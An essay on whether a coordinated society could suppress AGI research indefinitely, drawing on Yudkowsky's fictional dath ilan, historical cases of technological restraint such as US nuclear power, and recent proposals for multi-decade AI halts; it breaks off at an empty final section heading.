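# Whether a coordinated society could suppress AGI research indefinitely

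## What the fictional world of dath ilan did about AGI

Dath ilan is a parallel Earth in the fiction of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher. Its people are far better than ours at reasoning together and acting on the result. Some time before the stories begin, its leaders concluded that artificial general intelligence was too dangerous to develop in the open. They held back the computer industry, moved the research into one secret project and kept it there. The account is scattered across several texts, which were written years apart and are not always consistent. It is worth studying because people now seriously propose stopping AI development before it produces a machine that nobody can control, and this is an unusually concrete picture of doing so.

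Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in every field. Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers, or humanity, intend. Hachette Book Group's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a publisher's short biography, describes Yudkowsky as one of the founding researchers of alignment. He expects an AGI built before anyone solves alignment to kill everyone, and the plot makes sense only if dath ilan's leaders expect much the same.

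### The texts and the world in them

Yudkowsky introduced dath ilan on 1 April 2014 in a blog post, *My April Fools Day Confession*. Its narrator claims to be an average man from dath ilan who found himself in Yudkowsky's body and has since passed off his home world's common knowledge as original thought. A later April Fools' post, a question-and-answer session on Facebook, described more of dath ilan's customs and economics.

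The rest is glowfic, collaborative fiction in which authors take turns writing for their characters in an online thread. Glowfic Wiki's *dath ilan* lists the threads, which Yudkowsky writes under the pen name Iarwain. One character, Thellim, is a woman from dath ilan who turns up in other worlds, including in a story co-written with Alicorn. Another, Keltham, is the hero of *Project Lawful* (also known as *planecrash*), a story of more than a million words co-written with lintamande. As TV Tropes summarises the plot, Keltham arrives in a country allied with Hell, where the rulers conspire to extract his knowledge for their wars while hiding from him what Hell does to people. Much of what readers know about dath ilan comes from Keltham describing it to strangers, but he is an ordinary citizen, and there is much about his own world that he was never told.

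According to the Alignment Forum's *dath ilan*, Yudkowsky discarded much of the 2014 version and rebuilt the setting on the idea that the median person there is Eliezer Yudkowsky. Fans call such a setting a medianverse. Glowfic Wiki places the form close to utopian fiction, in that the author seriously considers what a world would look like if its typical inhabitant thought as the author does. Yudkowsky suggests that if ordinary people reasoned well and trusted one another's reasoning, they would have seen the danger of AGI early and done something about it.

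The setting favors that claim. About a billion people live in a society they call Civilization, with a single world government, Governance, and local governments for the cities. Their average IQ would be 143 on Earth's scale, after generations of state payments to encourage heritable intelligence. Schools teach everyone economics and decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Prediction markets, where traders bet on outcomes, inform many public decisions.

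The Keepers are an order whose members train much harder in reasoning than anyone else. They act as a counterweight to Governance, dath ilan's government. They also handle infohazards, which are ideas that can do harm just by being known. On Earth, the physicist Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. In *Dath Ilan*, Yudkowsky and Ravid describe his dath ilani equivalent, who took the idea of nuclear weapons to the Keepers before she took it to the government.

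Dath ilan does not ban things lightly, and its measures against AGI were a departure from how it normally runs itself. Few activities there are under strict rules that an individual can hardly opt out of. Aviation is one of them, because Civilization freezes its dead in the hope of reviving them, and a plane crash can destroy a brain beyond freezing, including the brain of someone on the ground who never agreed to the risk.

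### The secret meeting and the fifth of the smart people

The fullest account of the decision is a narrator's aside in one of the Thellim stories. A few generations before Thellim's time, the highest of the Keepers called the Nine Legislators, who sit at the top of Governance, to a secret meeting. Shortly afterwards, she and the Nine summoned the 324 Representatives to a closed emergency assembly. With the Nine beside her, she told the Representatives that the universe had proved harsher and more dangerous than people had hoped, and that Civilization would have to turn much of its effort from thriving to surviving.

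The proposed programme was to control, slow or halt several major technologies. Enforcing this would require Civilization to accept far more pervasive electronic surveillance than anybody had previously considered allowing. Roughly a fifth of the world's smart people, "present and future", should appear to burn out or retire, then work in private on a new project under maximum security.

She did not give the Representatives her reasons, though in principle she could have. Civilization had not yet built any means of keeping the information from spreading, so telling 324 people would have added a noticeable risk. The politicians therefore had to judge a plan for mass surveillance largely by their trust in her. The public did not learn the reason either.

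The most surprising number in the passage is the share of smart people working on the project, which is one fifth. Yudkowsky doesn't define "smart", but if it meant the ablest one in a thousand out of a billion people, the project would need 200,000 of them, plus a fifth of each new cohort for as long as it ran. A society that only wanted AGI never to exist would have little use for such a workforce. It would need inspectors and police, and perhaps a few experts to tell them what to look for.

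The other texts identify the danger by inference. The narrator of the 2014 confession remembers that nobody in dath ilan talked about nanotechnology, engineered superviruses or advanced machine intelligence. He finds the silence conspicuous because dath ilan's serious people were certainly imaginative enough to think of them. In the question-and-answer session, somebody asked what dath ilan's biggest problem was. Yudkowsky, in character, supposed that it was AGI, because nobody there had ever mentioned the subject, computing had advanced slowly by Earth's standards, and his schooling had prepared him to reason correctly about AGI as soon as anyone on Earth brought it up. AGI is therefore the chief danger in the stories, though probably not the only one the Keeper had in mind when she spoke of several technologies.

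### Stalled chips and a single hidden site

AI depends on compute, the processing power needed to train or run a system, which developers count in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Better chips make each operation cheaper, so a government that can restrict chips might be able to keep the largest systems out of private hands. How well this works depends on how much developers can do with better methods on old hardware.

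In dath ilan, the serious people held back chip development. The confession's narrator recalls that computing technology stalled about ten years before he left. Having since seen Earth's computers, he is reasonably certain that his world could have built faster ones if its leaders had thought it wise. Yudkowsky, speaking as himself, was blunter in a September 2021 online chat published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. He said he had written about a world coordinated enough to shut down all progress in its computing industry and to make powerful computers only "in a single worldwide hidden base". He mentioned this in passing to show how much coordination a real solution of that kind would take.

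Keltham describes a softer method, in which the Keepers bid in prediction markets on proposed policies, sometimes without explaining why. The policies they bid against mostly aren't adopted. They have bid against a stronger push to teach average children "computer-science", and the only harm they would specify was that people would later vote it a bad idea. Keltham supposes that the subject damages some people's thinking in a way the Keepers would rather not describe. He also recognizes that a corrupt order of Keepers could steer all of Civilization in the same way, and that nobody outside the order could easily tell.

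By contrast, dath ilan publicized the mathematics of alignment. According to the confession, a dry-sounding question in decision theory got a surprising amount of publicity there. The question was whether an agent able to rewrite itself would endorse its own way of making decisions. The narrator guesses that the secret AI developers were relying on this theory and wanted as many people as possible to look for mistakes in it, even though almost none of dath ilan's billion people knew that anyone was trying to build AI. In the question-and-answer session, Yudkowsky adds that general education also covered the orthogonality thesis and Goodhart's curse. The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of any level of intelligence can have almost any goal. Goodhart's curse is that when a system pushes hard on a measurable stand-in for what people want, it tends to find the cases where the stand-in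 differs from what they want. The teachers present these as lessons about hypothetical aliens and malfunctioning economies.

The later stories add the most extreme measure. Dath ilan has cut itself off from its past by hiding all the old books and mothballing all the old cities. Keltham calls this the Great Screen and does not know its purpose. At one point he wonders whether it conceals the existence of gods, and realizes that he has never come across any standard speculation about very powerful artificial agents, though the topic is an obvious one.

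Brennan's *dark ilan*, a piece of fan fiction that is not part of Yudkowsky's canon, offers an explanation for why dath ilan hid its history. A Keeper says the real secret is how fast computers can improve, which anyone could infer from the dates in a history book. The hero, who lives in the secret laboratory because he worked out the truth about AGI, objects that keeping this secret would require hiding only a century or two, not whether fire came before farming. The same objection applies to Yudkowsky's original, unless the Screen protects some further secret.

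### Where the accounts disagree

The most awkward difference between the texts is the date. In the confession, computing has been stalled for about ten years, but in the Thellim story the Keeper's assembly took place a few generations ago, perhaps fifty to a hundred years. Both dates could be right if controls came first and a full stop only much later, but Yudkowsky has not written that history.

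The accounts also differ on how far computing was stopped. It has "stalled" in the confession, is only slow in the question-and-answer session, and has shut down everywhere except the hidden base in the 2021 chat. The people in charge are "the serious people" and a group called the shadarak in the confession, but Keepers and Legislators in the later stories. The Great Screen does not appear in the confession.

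Some of this inconsistency arises because the author improvised the world over seven years or more. Glowfic Wiki warns that details in the early posts and threads may no longer hold, including those in *but hurting people is wrong*, an early thread and the only one set partly inside dath ilan. The date still matters for anyone who wants to draw a lesson, because a ten-year halt can rely on the people who ordered it, while the founders of a halt that began generations ago are dead or frozen, and it now depends on successors who never sat in the closed assembly and learned the reasons secondhand.

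### A stop with a condition attached

The leaders of dath ilan ended open AGI research but continued it in secret, intending to build AGI once they had solved alignment. The confession mentions dath ilan's AI developers in passing. The hidden base also makes powerful computers, which a world that had renounced their main use would have little reason to make. In the Keltham story, Civilization even has plans to build a deliberately limited AI in an emergency, using every safeguard its researchers had worked out by then.

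Slowing AGI development means continuing it at a lower rate. A pause is a stop with a planned end date or a stated condition for resuming. Indefinite suppression is a stop with no planned end, so it has to hold for generations. By these definitions, dath ilan has a very long pause on AGI, to be lifted when alignment is solved. An ordinary citizen such as Keltham could not tell which of these policies was in place, because he doesn't know that development has stopped or what would allow it to resume.

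Each of the three takes continuing work. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, a 2023 essay about the real Earth, Yudkowsky calls for a ceiling on the compute that anyone may use to train an AI system, which governments would lower over the years as training methods become more efficient. A fixed ceiling would gradually allow more capable systems. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after ten years a training run within the original ceiling could do what had once taken about a thousand times as much compute.

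In the stories, Keltham explains that only about a hundred people a year in dath ilan die permanently. Everyone else is cryonically preserved until Civilization is powerful enough to revive them. The stories do not say how long that will take, but a long-range prediction market in which Keepers may trade puts the chance that it will happen at 97 percent. Keltham thinks this is absurdly high for a forecast about the far future, because it implies that the Keepers could make thirty such statements and be wrong about one. He takes it to reflect something that the Keepers know they could do if they had to, and that nobody else knows about.

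He specifies that the number is the probability that the frozen actually return. That requires Civilization to survive, the bodies to stay safe, and the technology to be possible and to work, so each of these must have a probability of at least 97 percent.

Yudkowsky has reportedly confirmed that he meant the figure to be about AGI: dath ilan would solve alignment in 97 percent of possible worlds. The market price doesn't imply this by itself, but it does if reviving the dead requires an aligned superintelligence, because then the chance of getting one must be at least as high as the chance of revival. But a patient Civilization might learn to repair frozen brains by slower means and never build AGI. In that case the price implies only that Civilization very probably avoids building a misaligned AGI, and the chance of solving alignment could be almost anything. Some readers raised this objection,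 and also doubted that anyone could be 97 percent sure of a procedure without having carried it out at least a few times. Yudkowsky can still decide what is true in his own story, and on his reading the number reflects his confidence in what a competent society could manage, given time.

Among other questions, the story leaves open whether any society could suppress AGI research indefinitely. The highest Keeper had to persuade only one world government and had no foreign rival who might continue the research anyway. When readers asked how dath ilan had overcome some difficulty, Yudkowsky often answered that its people are good at coordinating, which restates the premise.

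Another question is whether the stop would last. A pause that ends when researchers solve alignment has to hold for as long as that work takes, and in the later stories it has already taken generations. If alignment turned out to have no solution, the pause would become indefinite suppression without anybody having decided on it.

People disagree about what this implies for Earth, which has many governments, an average IQ of 100 and a large AI industry. In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky said that Earth "was never going to go down that route". Others who have looked at technologies that real societies could have built but did not are less sure.

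## The view that societies can leave a technology unbuilt

By 2022, people who feared AI had spent well over a decade on how to design a safe superintelligence, and most of them regarded slowing AI down as hopeless. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, argued that they were applying a double standard, because designing a machine that could take over the world without harming it is also absurdly ambitious, and they had tried anyway. Her first guess was that people should "probably" slow AI, but she did not insist on it and wanted them to think about it before dismissing it. Her definition of slowing ranged from a fall in funding to a halt on certain kinds of system until researchers were confident of their safety, which for some systems could mean forever.

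Grace's main evidence is that restraint is common, meaning that people often choose not to develop or use attractive technologies within their reach. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also lists nuclear energy, fracking, new recreational drugs and the genetic modification of humans. Hardly any country pursues the last of these, even though it might make the country more competitive. She thinks an AI that would kill its makers is an easier case because it is worthless to them. They might build one by mistake, but they have no economic reason to build one deliberately.

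She also thinks economic forces are weaker than people assume, even when nobody resists them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mold on bacteria in 1928, when bacterial illness was killing some 300,000 Americans a year, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. The delay is good evidence that technologies don't inevitably arrive on a fixed schedule, but weaker evidence that societies can hold them back, since it came from neglect and ended once somebody tried hard.

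Dath ilan coordinates through a world government and the Keepers. Grace points out that most coordination works very differently. Nearly everybody avoids eating sand because it would be bad for them individually, and avoids Victorian dress because it would look odd. If AI is as dangerous as she fears, good information might be enough to keep most people from building it, and countries with similar interests might pass similar laws without a treaty. She grants that this would not stop people who are irrational or have unusual values. A few such holdouts might matter for AGI, though they hardly matter for most technologies.

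### When racing makes sense

The usual reply is that if one country stops, another will build the technology first. Grace answers with small two-player games in which each player decides whether to build, and building subtracts one unit from that player's payoff.

In an arms race, a player who builds alone takes the other's ten units, so building is the better choice whatever the other does. In what Grace calls the suicide race, any building destroys everything both players have, so neither has a reason to start. Suppose instead that building has a 50 percent chance of destroying everything and otherwise works like the arms race. If the other player holds back, building is worth −1 on average (half of 9 plus half of −11) and holding back is worth 0. If the other player builds, building is worth −6 and holding back is worth −10, so each player does best by making the same choice as the other.

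With these payoffs, each player should build whatever the other does if the chance of catastrophe is below 45 percent, and neither should build if it is above 90 percent. In between, they should match each other. Grace says she made up the payoffs, and the thresholds depend heavily on her assumption that extinction is no worse for a player than losing everything to a rival. If extinction were ten times as bad, the lower threshold would fall from 45 percent to about 8 percent. In the surveys Grace cites, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5 to 10 percent. That range includes the 8 percent threshold, so these figures leave it unclear whether the world is in an arms race.

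The argument that "they will build it anyway" therefore doesn't settle the matter. Restraint may still be unstable, though, because over most of the favorable range a player should hold back only when it expects the other to do the same, and it needs some way of finding out whether the other will.

### What counts as a resisted temptation

Grace's examples vary in quality, and AI Impacts later tried to collect cases more carefully. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for situations where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but passed it up because of harm that would mostly fall on others. In a true case, therefore, the technology must have been feasible and must have tempted people able to build it. They must also have declined for some reason other than its price, which rules out most abandoned prototypes.

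Few cases have been properly examined against this standard. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that its researchers have investigated (geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials) and eleven more that they consider plausible, including airships and the use of nuclear explosions in construction.

Geoengineering is the example with the most money at stake. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), spraying particles into the stratosphere could stop or reverse global warming for $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and by mid-century the benefit to the world would be about a thousand times the cost. Governments hold back because nobody has shown that the risks are small. The evidence is missing partly because most climate scientists oppose the research and campaigners have blocked particular experiments.

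In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first one took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes much of this to incentives, since regulators get blamed for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful.

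The most serious doubt about all three cases, raised in the same essay, is whether the people who declined were tempted at all. Earlier vaccines would have saved many lives, but Pfizer might not have earned much more from them. Most of the gain from cleaner power goes to people who breathe the air, and utilities cannot charge them for it. AI Impacts cannot say whether the private gain that might have tempted people was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. It expects AI companies to capture more of the value they create, and points to Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI.

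### Why the record looks thin

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas considers a wider range of cases. He defines restraint more strictly than Grace defines slowing, as a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely, and distinguishes delays from deliberate abandonment.

Societies have delayed some technologies and abandoned others. Investors in England avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima was abandoned. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, known as "death dust". A Soviet committee ended OGAS, an early version of the internet. States dropped most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they considered or began. In the early 1990s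 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, closed a ten-year AI effort to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more applied computing.

Maas argues that any such list is probably too short. People remember arms races and failed treaties better than weapons that nobody built, and records of some decisions never reached a public archive. When a state did turn down a promising technology, later observers tend to conclude that it would never have worked, and that the state would have raced to build it otherwise. This makes the claim that technologies are inevitable almost impossible to refute, because observers can dismiss every counterexample as unworkable.

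Maas finds real concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public opinion in only a few cases. Often the people in charge thought, rightly or wrongly, that the technology was unworkable, too expensive or redundant. In other cases they were caught up in bureaucratic infighting, political instability or diplomatic haggling. Maas takes some comfort from this variety because it gives lawyers more options than a global ban. Treaties ended the American weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era, but governments can also change how policymakers see a technology, which agencies stand to gain from it, or what hardware attracts investment. Early funding for a rival approach to AI may have unintentionally held back neural networks, the basis of today's systems, by decades.

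Maas does not expect AI to be easy to give up. Countries and companies have found it easier to give up a technology when its benefits were distant and uncertain and there was nothing to sell in the meantime, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. In 2022, Maas judged that AI had these features weakly or not at all. Since then, it has become much harder to claim that AI developers have nothing to sell in the meantime.

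### American nuclear power after 1978

Nuclear power in the United States is the case with the best numbers. Jeffrey Heninger, who carried out the AI Impacts case studies, used it in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, also from AI Impacts, to answer people who thought that stopping AI for long would take a global police state. No US nuclear plant begun after 1978 was finished until 2023, because regulation made new plants too expensive. Growth and innovation continued in other industries, although someone told in 1978 about the coming halt might have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a dictatorship.

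In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear plants would supply 55.8 percent of American electricity by 2000, down from its earlier forecasts. The share reached about 20 percent in the late 1980s and stayed there.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), the companion study on nuclear power, recounts how the opposition began locally. Protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, in 1964, and similar protests gave rise to national organizations. These organizations never won an outright political victory, even after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, kept tightening its rules, sometimes when a plant was already half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Companies stopped starting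 new reactors after 1978, according to AI Impacts, or after 1977, according to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*. Construction of the next one began in 2013, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

Nobody appears to have planned this. AI Impacts could not establish whether activists had deliberately used the rules to stifle the industry or whether the regulator had no incentive to see plants completed. Either way, the country held back a major technology for 35 years without secrecy, a world government or a law banning it.

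The effects spread beyond the cancelled plants. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity had cut the cost of a new plant by a steady fraction. With few new plants and few small experiments, engineers stopped learning how to build plants cheaply. Heninger believes that this slowed research worldwide. He notes that an experimental molten-salt reactor now running in China follows one that Oak Ridge National Laboratory operated from 1965 to 1969, and takes this as a sign that when regulation stifles a center of innovation, the work doesn't simply move abroad. He thinks it is harder to stop countries from copying a technology that already exists.

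To estimate what Americans gave up by resisting nuclear power, AI Impacts supposes that a fifth of the country's electricity moved from coal to nuclear, and that under lighter rules nuclear would be $20 cheaper per megawatt-hour. Americans use about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year, so they would save $16 billion a year, or roughly 4 percent of their electricity bill. Cleaner air would also prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year. However, replacing natural gas with nuclear would save almost no money, and gas took most of coal's lost share between 2010 and 2022, so by then Americans were giving up much less by resisting nuclear power.

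France turned to nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis, with no public or parliamentary debate, and now gets 70 percent of its electricity from it. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and had closed all four of their plants by 1990. Germany closed its last plants in April 2023. The Italian vote was mainly meant to keep reactors out of Italy, so French reactors did not defeat its purpose. But a country that gave up AGI for fear of extinction would gain very little if another country went ahead.

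The American stall in nuclear construction is now ending. AI companies hope to get between 5 and 50 gigawatts of extra power from nuclear energy by 2028 and are pressing for faster construction, according to AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025). President Trump responded in May 2025 by ordering faster licensing and setting a goal of 400 gigawatts by 2050, about four times present capacity, according to World Nuclear Association's *United States of America*. *America's nuclear dry spell is over* (Kaufman, 2026) reports that Kairos Power broke ground in Tennessee on 17 April 2026 on a reactor meant to supply Google's data centers, and that TerraPower followed in Wyoming six days later. Many other planned projects still lack financing or a builder, but rules that had seemed fixed began to loosen once large companies wanted nuclear power badly enough.

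### How far the cases carry

The nuclear case illustrates the objection that low demand explains much of why societies left some technologies unbuilt. Cheap gas made it easier for regulators to restrict reactors, just as the lack of extra profit made it easier for ethics boards to discourage challenge trials. A reader made a related point in the LessWrong discussion of *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, arguing that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, so politicians will find AI's benefits much harder to turn down than those of a reactor. Heninger answers that politicians hear promises like this about every new technology and cannot easily tell which are true. That was a fair reply in 2023, but it gets weaker as AI companies bring in revenue.

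Many of the cases were also only delays. The strep A trials resumed, and the scientific taboo on geoengineering research broke in 2006 when the editor of a major climate journal defied it. Within two years the number of papers grew more than twentyfold. A taboo is not a very secure restraint if one respected person can end it. Heninger says most of his evidence concerns global pauses of about 50 years. He thinks it is useful for judging a 100-year pause, but much less useful for a 1,000-year one.

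Grace would reply that 50 years is much better than nothing, and that people too often treat a temporary delay as worthless. An economic model in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) supports her. Because a society cannot undo a dangerous technology, holding back now preserves the option of stopping altogether if it later learns that the danger is real. But a society also learns by building. *Technology Speed Limits* judges that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature in hindsight, since stronger systems had done no significant harm and had taught researchers a lot about the benefits and dangers.

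The weakness I would press hardest, if the claim is that restraint is *common*, is the way people found the cases.

 

AI Impacts looked only for examples of restraint, by brainstorming, asking around and searching related writing. Nobody compiled a matching list of technologies that frightened people but were built anyway. Without one, we can't tell whether societies resist one dangerous technology in three or one in a hundred. Maas is right that forgotten cases of restraint bias the count the other way, but nobody knows how large either bias is, so we can't assume they cancel. The three investigated cases also may not be fully independent. AI Impacts traces each to between 1964 and 1974, and a single change in Western attitudes to risk could explain all three.

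A fairer sample would start from predictions that people made before they knew the outcome. Karpf's *The myth of technological inevitability* includes one from 1998, when Richard Seed, who wanted to clone humans, said, "There's no way you can stop science." Human cloning has not become a normal practice anywhere. We can't tell from one failed prediction how often such predictions fail, but it counts against the strong claim that people will build whatever they can.

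The most important difference between nuclear power and AI is how much failure a society can tolerate. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as risky as one, so a policy that prevents most plants from being built prevents most of the harm. AI Impacts concedes that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case norms and regulations as effective as those on nuclear power would not be enough.

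### What RAND took from four other technologies

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organization, compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose them because influential people were already proposing to govern AI on those models. He was not looking specifically for examples of restraint, and restraint clearly failed in one of the four.

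For a time, the American national security establishment limited the spread of strong encryption with the cooperation of universities and companies. The consensus behind this broke down as banks and online shops came to need encryption. The government kept its export controls, but American software firms lost business to foreign ones, and the users who worried the government most got strong encryption anyway. After a critical National Academies report in 1996, the controls largely fell apart within a few years. The deliberately weakened "export-grade" standards they left behind were still causing security holes decades later.

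Vermeer draws three main lessons from the comparison. First, controls work better on physical things, such as uranium, than on software and knowledge. Second, controls need lasting agreement on norms for the technology, which is easier to reach when people agree on the danger. Biologists had that agreement in the 1970s, when they paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, but much less of it when they later argued over editing human embryos. Third, governments have to work with the companies and researchers who develop a technology. The biologists wrote their own safety guidelines with the help of the National Academies, whereas the encryption controls lost support partly because companies felt shut out of the decisions. He concludes that a moratorium on AI research is unlikely to succeed without a consensus on the risks, and observes that even many signatories of the 2023 pause letter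 ignored it. An incident that made the danger obvious to the public might change this.

Vermeer argues that the right model for AI depends on what AI turns out to be like. If dangerous systems need enormous resources and equipment that inspectors can monitor, governments could borrow from nuclear controls, including an international agency. If people can eventually build such systems on ordinary computers, there may be nothing physical to control. He warns that a government that tries to restrict them anyway could repeat the experience with encryption.

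## The view that a halt only buys time

One reply to Grace's defense of temporary delays is that a delay is only as valuable as what gets done during it. Even people who badly want AI development to stop make this argument. Yudkowsky made it in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the September 2021 online chat where he ruled out dath ilan's route for Earth. A participant asks whether it is hopeless to try to make every AI project harder by stirring up public fear of the research. Yudkowsky supposes that this might gain three months, or two years, and asks, "What's that delay for, if we all die at the end?"

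In Yudkowsky's scenario, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, would build AGI first and might have the sense not to run it at full power. Another company would get there a year later, and if that company was Anthropic, it might hold back too. Within about two more years the technology would reach Facebook's AI researchers, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies that steal code from one another, and somebody would run it at too high a power. He thought that a handful of cooperating companies could not prevent this, and that a handful of major governments could do so only if they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. The first builder could prevent it only by aligning an AGI strong enough to stop everyone else, which he thought was too hard to do in two years.

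Yudkowsky thought even a short delay had some value. In a preface, he wrote that it is better for the world to end in a year than immediately, and added, "Maybe the horse will sing." The line refers to an old story in which a condemned man wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to sing, reasoning that a lot can happen in a year. Yudkowsky objected to a campaign whose supporters could not describe how it would end in success.

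### What changed by 2026

In his April 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky argues for an international law against making AI more capable. Countries would gather the specialized chips that train and run large AIs into a limited number of data centers, and use them only under international supervision. If somebody built an unsupervised data center and diplomacy failed, the countries behind the ban would destroy it with conventional weapons. He would apply this even to North Korea, which has around 50 nuclear bombs, though he doubts it would retaliate with them.

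This apparent reversal is consistent with the 2021 argument. Yudkowsky had said that major governments could not stop the next builder if they were unwilling to go to war, and the 2026 plan depends on governments willing to use force. He now takes the possibility of such governments more seriously. In 2021 he expected public fear to produce a government AI project, which would be harder to improve than DeepMind. By 2026 he had told the sponsors of a proposed national ban on new data centers that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from a data center abroad, and they had added a limit on chip exports. He was amazed that politicians had listened. He also points out that some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought only a world dictatorship could stop every country from getting nuclear weapons, but that without one, the weapons spread much more slowly than those people had feared.

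His opinion of partial measures has not changed. He writes that if governments shut down 5 percent of AI research, everyone would die slightly later, rather than 5 percent of people being saved. If one company quits, its researchers move to competitors. He also still thinks that nobody is close to controlling a superintelligence. The essay does not describe any circumstances in which governments could relax the law, so his question from 2021 applies to his own proposal.

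He and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answer it in *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say it cannot, because researchers would eventually find much cheaper ways to build AI or some rogue group would get around the ban. They also oppose a permanent ban, because it would probably require draconian control over people's thoughts and activities, and because they want humanity's descendants to be free to become whatever they wish. They hope for a ban of several decades, during which biotechnology could produce people intelligent enough to solve alignment.

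### What the time could be for

In *Introducing Plan A*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wants readers to ask every politician with an AI policy whether they have a vision of where it all ends up. People who have tried to answer mostly propose some mix of alignment research, more capable humans, better institutions and a single careful project, but they disagree widely about how long each would take.

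Alignment research is the obvious use of the time. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but does not write on its behalf, expects AI systems to do much of this research because human researchers are few and slow. He thinks the first few years of a halt would be the most valuable. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 and use the interval for safety work. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote it, told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so".

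MIRI wants a longer halt. Its *Summary* (2026) of an earlier paper recommends that humanity first build an "off switch", the ability to monitor and restrict AI development, and then probably use it for a long-term halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues draft a treaty-like text that could stay in force for decades. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but still not be enough. They do not claim to know that alignment will take decades, but experts disagree about how hard it is, and leaders can end a long halt early more easily than they can extend one that is about to expire.

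Making people more intelligent would take longer still. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein might learn to notice their own rationalizations, and so stop believing in clever ideas that don't work. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) sets a target of many people seven standard deviations above average. About one person in a trillion would reach that level by chance, and a trillion is several times the number of people who have ever lived.

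Many of the proposed enhancement methods select or edit embryos. Suppose the first enhanced children were born five years into a halt and took 25 years to grow up and train. Yudkowsky and Soares say that enhanced researchers would then need "years or decades" to solve the alignment problem, so the halt would have to last well over 30 years. Enhancing adults would be quicker, but the supplement's reading list describes some of the ideas for doing so as speculations. Carlsmith discusses another route, whole brain emulation, in which a computer runs a faithful copy of a human brain. Copies could work faster than people and in large numbers. He cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, and he thinks the technology is still quite far off, though advanced AI could bring it closer.

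Enhanced people might also be dangerous. Beren Millidge argues this in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025), and Carlsmith notes that the usual arguments for expecting an AI to seek power also apply to humans. In the comments on *AI 2040*, a co-author worries that the "superbabies" might race to superintelligence faster than anyone else could. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that modestly smarter people would have the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else, and that society could start with visibly altruistic people and enhance them slowly. Their reply is fairly convincing for people slightly smarter than Einstein, but less so for people with IQs in the 300s, the level that Millidge says advocates of enhancement might eventually reach.

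Better institutions are the least definite of the proposed endings to a halt. Scher and colleagues think world leaders will want "at least years" to deal with unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power, even if alignment turns out to be easy. The *AI 2040* author who worried about superbabies suggests that, over a few decades, public reasoning might improve, lie detectors might become widely available, and developers might have to prove their systems safe before building them, but adds that the world could also become worse prepared. Carlsmith mentions the option of using a halt to improve collective decision-making before deciding whether to build superintelligence at all. Nobody gives a schedule for these improvements, and setting one seems hard.

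The last candidate is a single careful project, which is what dath ilan has. In 2021 Yudkowsky wanted AI companies to let small, vetted teams work without publishing anything. He thought that ideas known to all 150 people in a company would leak, and that if a project became secretive only in its final months, its rivals would already have most of what they needed. He said that even with a breakthrough in alignment, the project would need some minimum time to use it, but he didn't estimate how much. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for lifting their restrictions. Such a project cannot replace the halt, because everyone else would still have to stop AGI research while it works. It would also give a few people enormous power, which is one of Carlsmith's main worries.

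### Collapse or permanence

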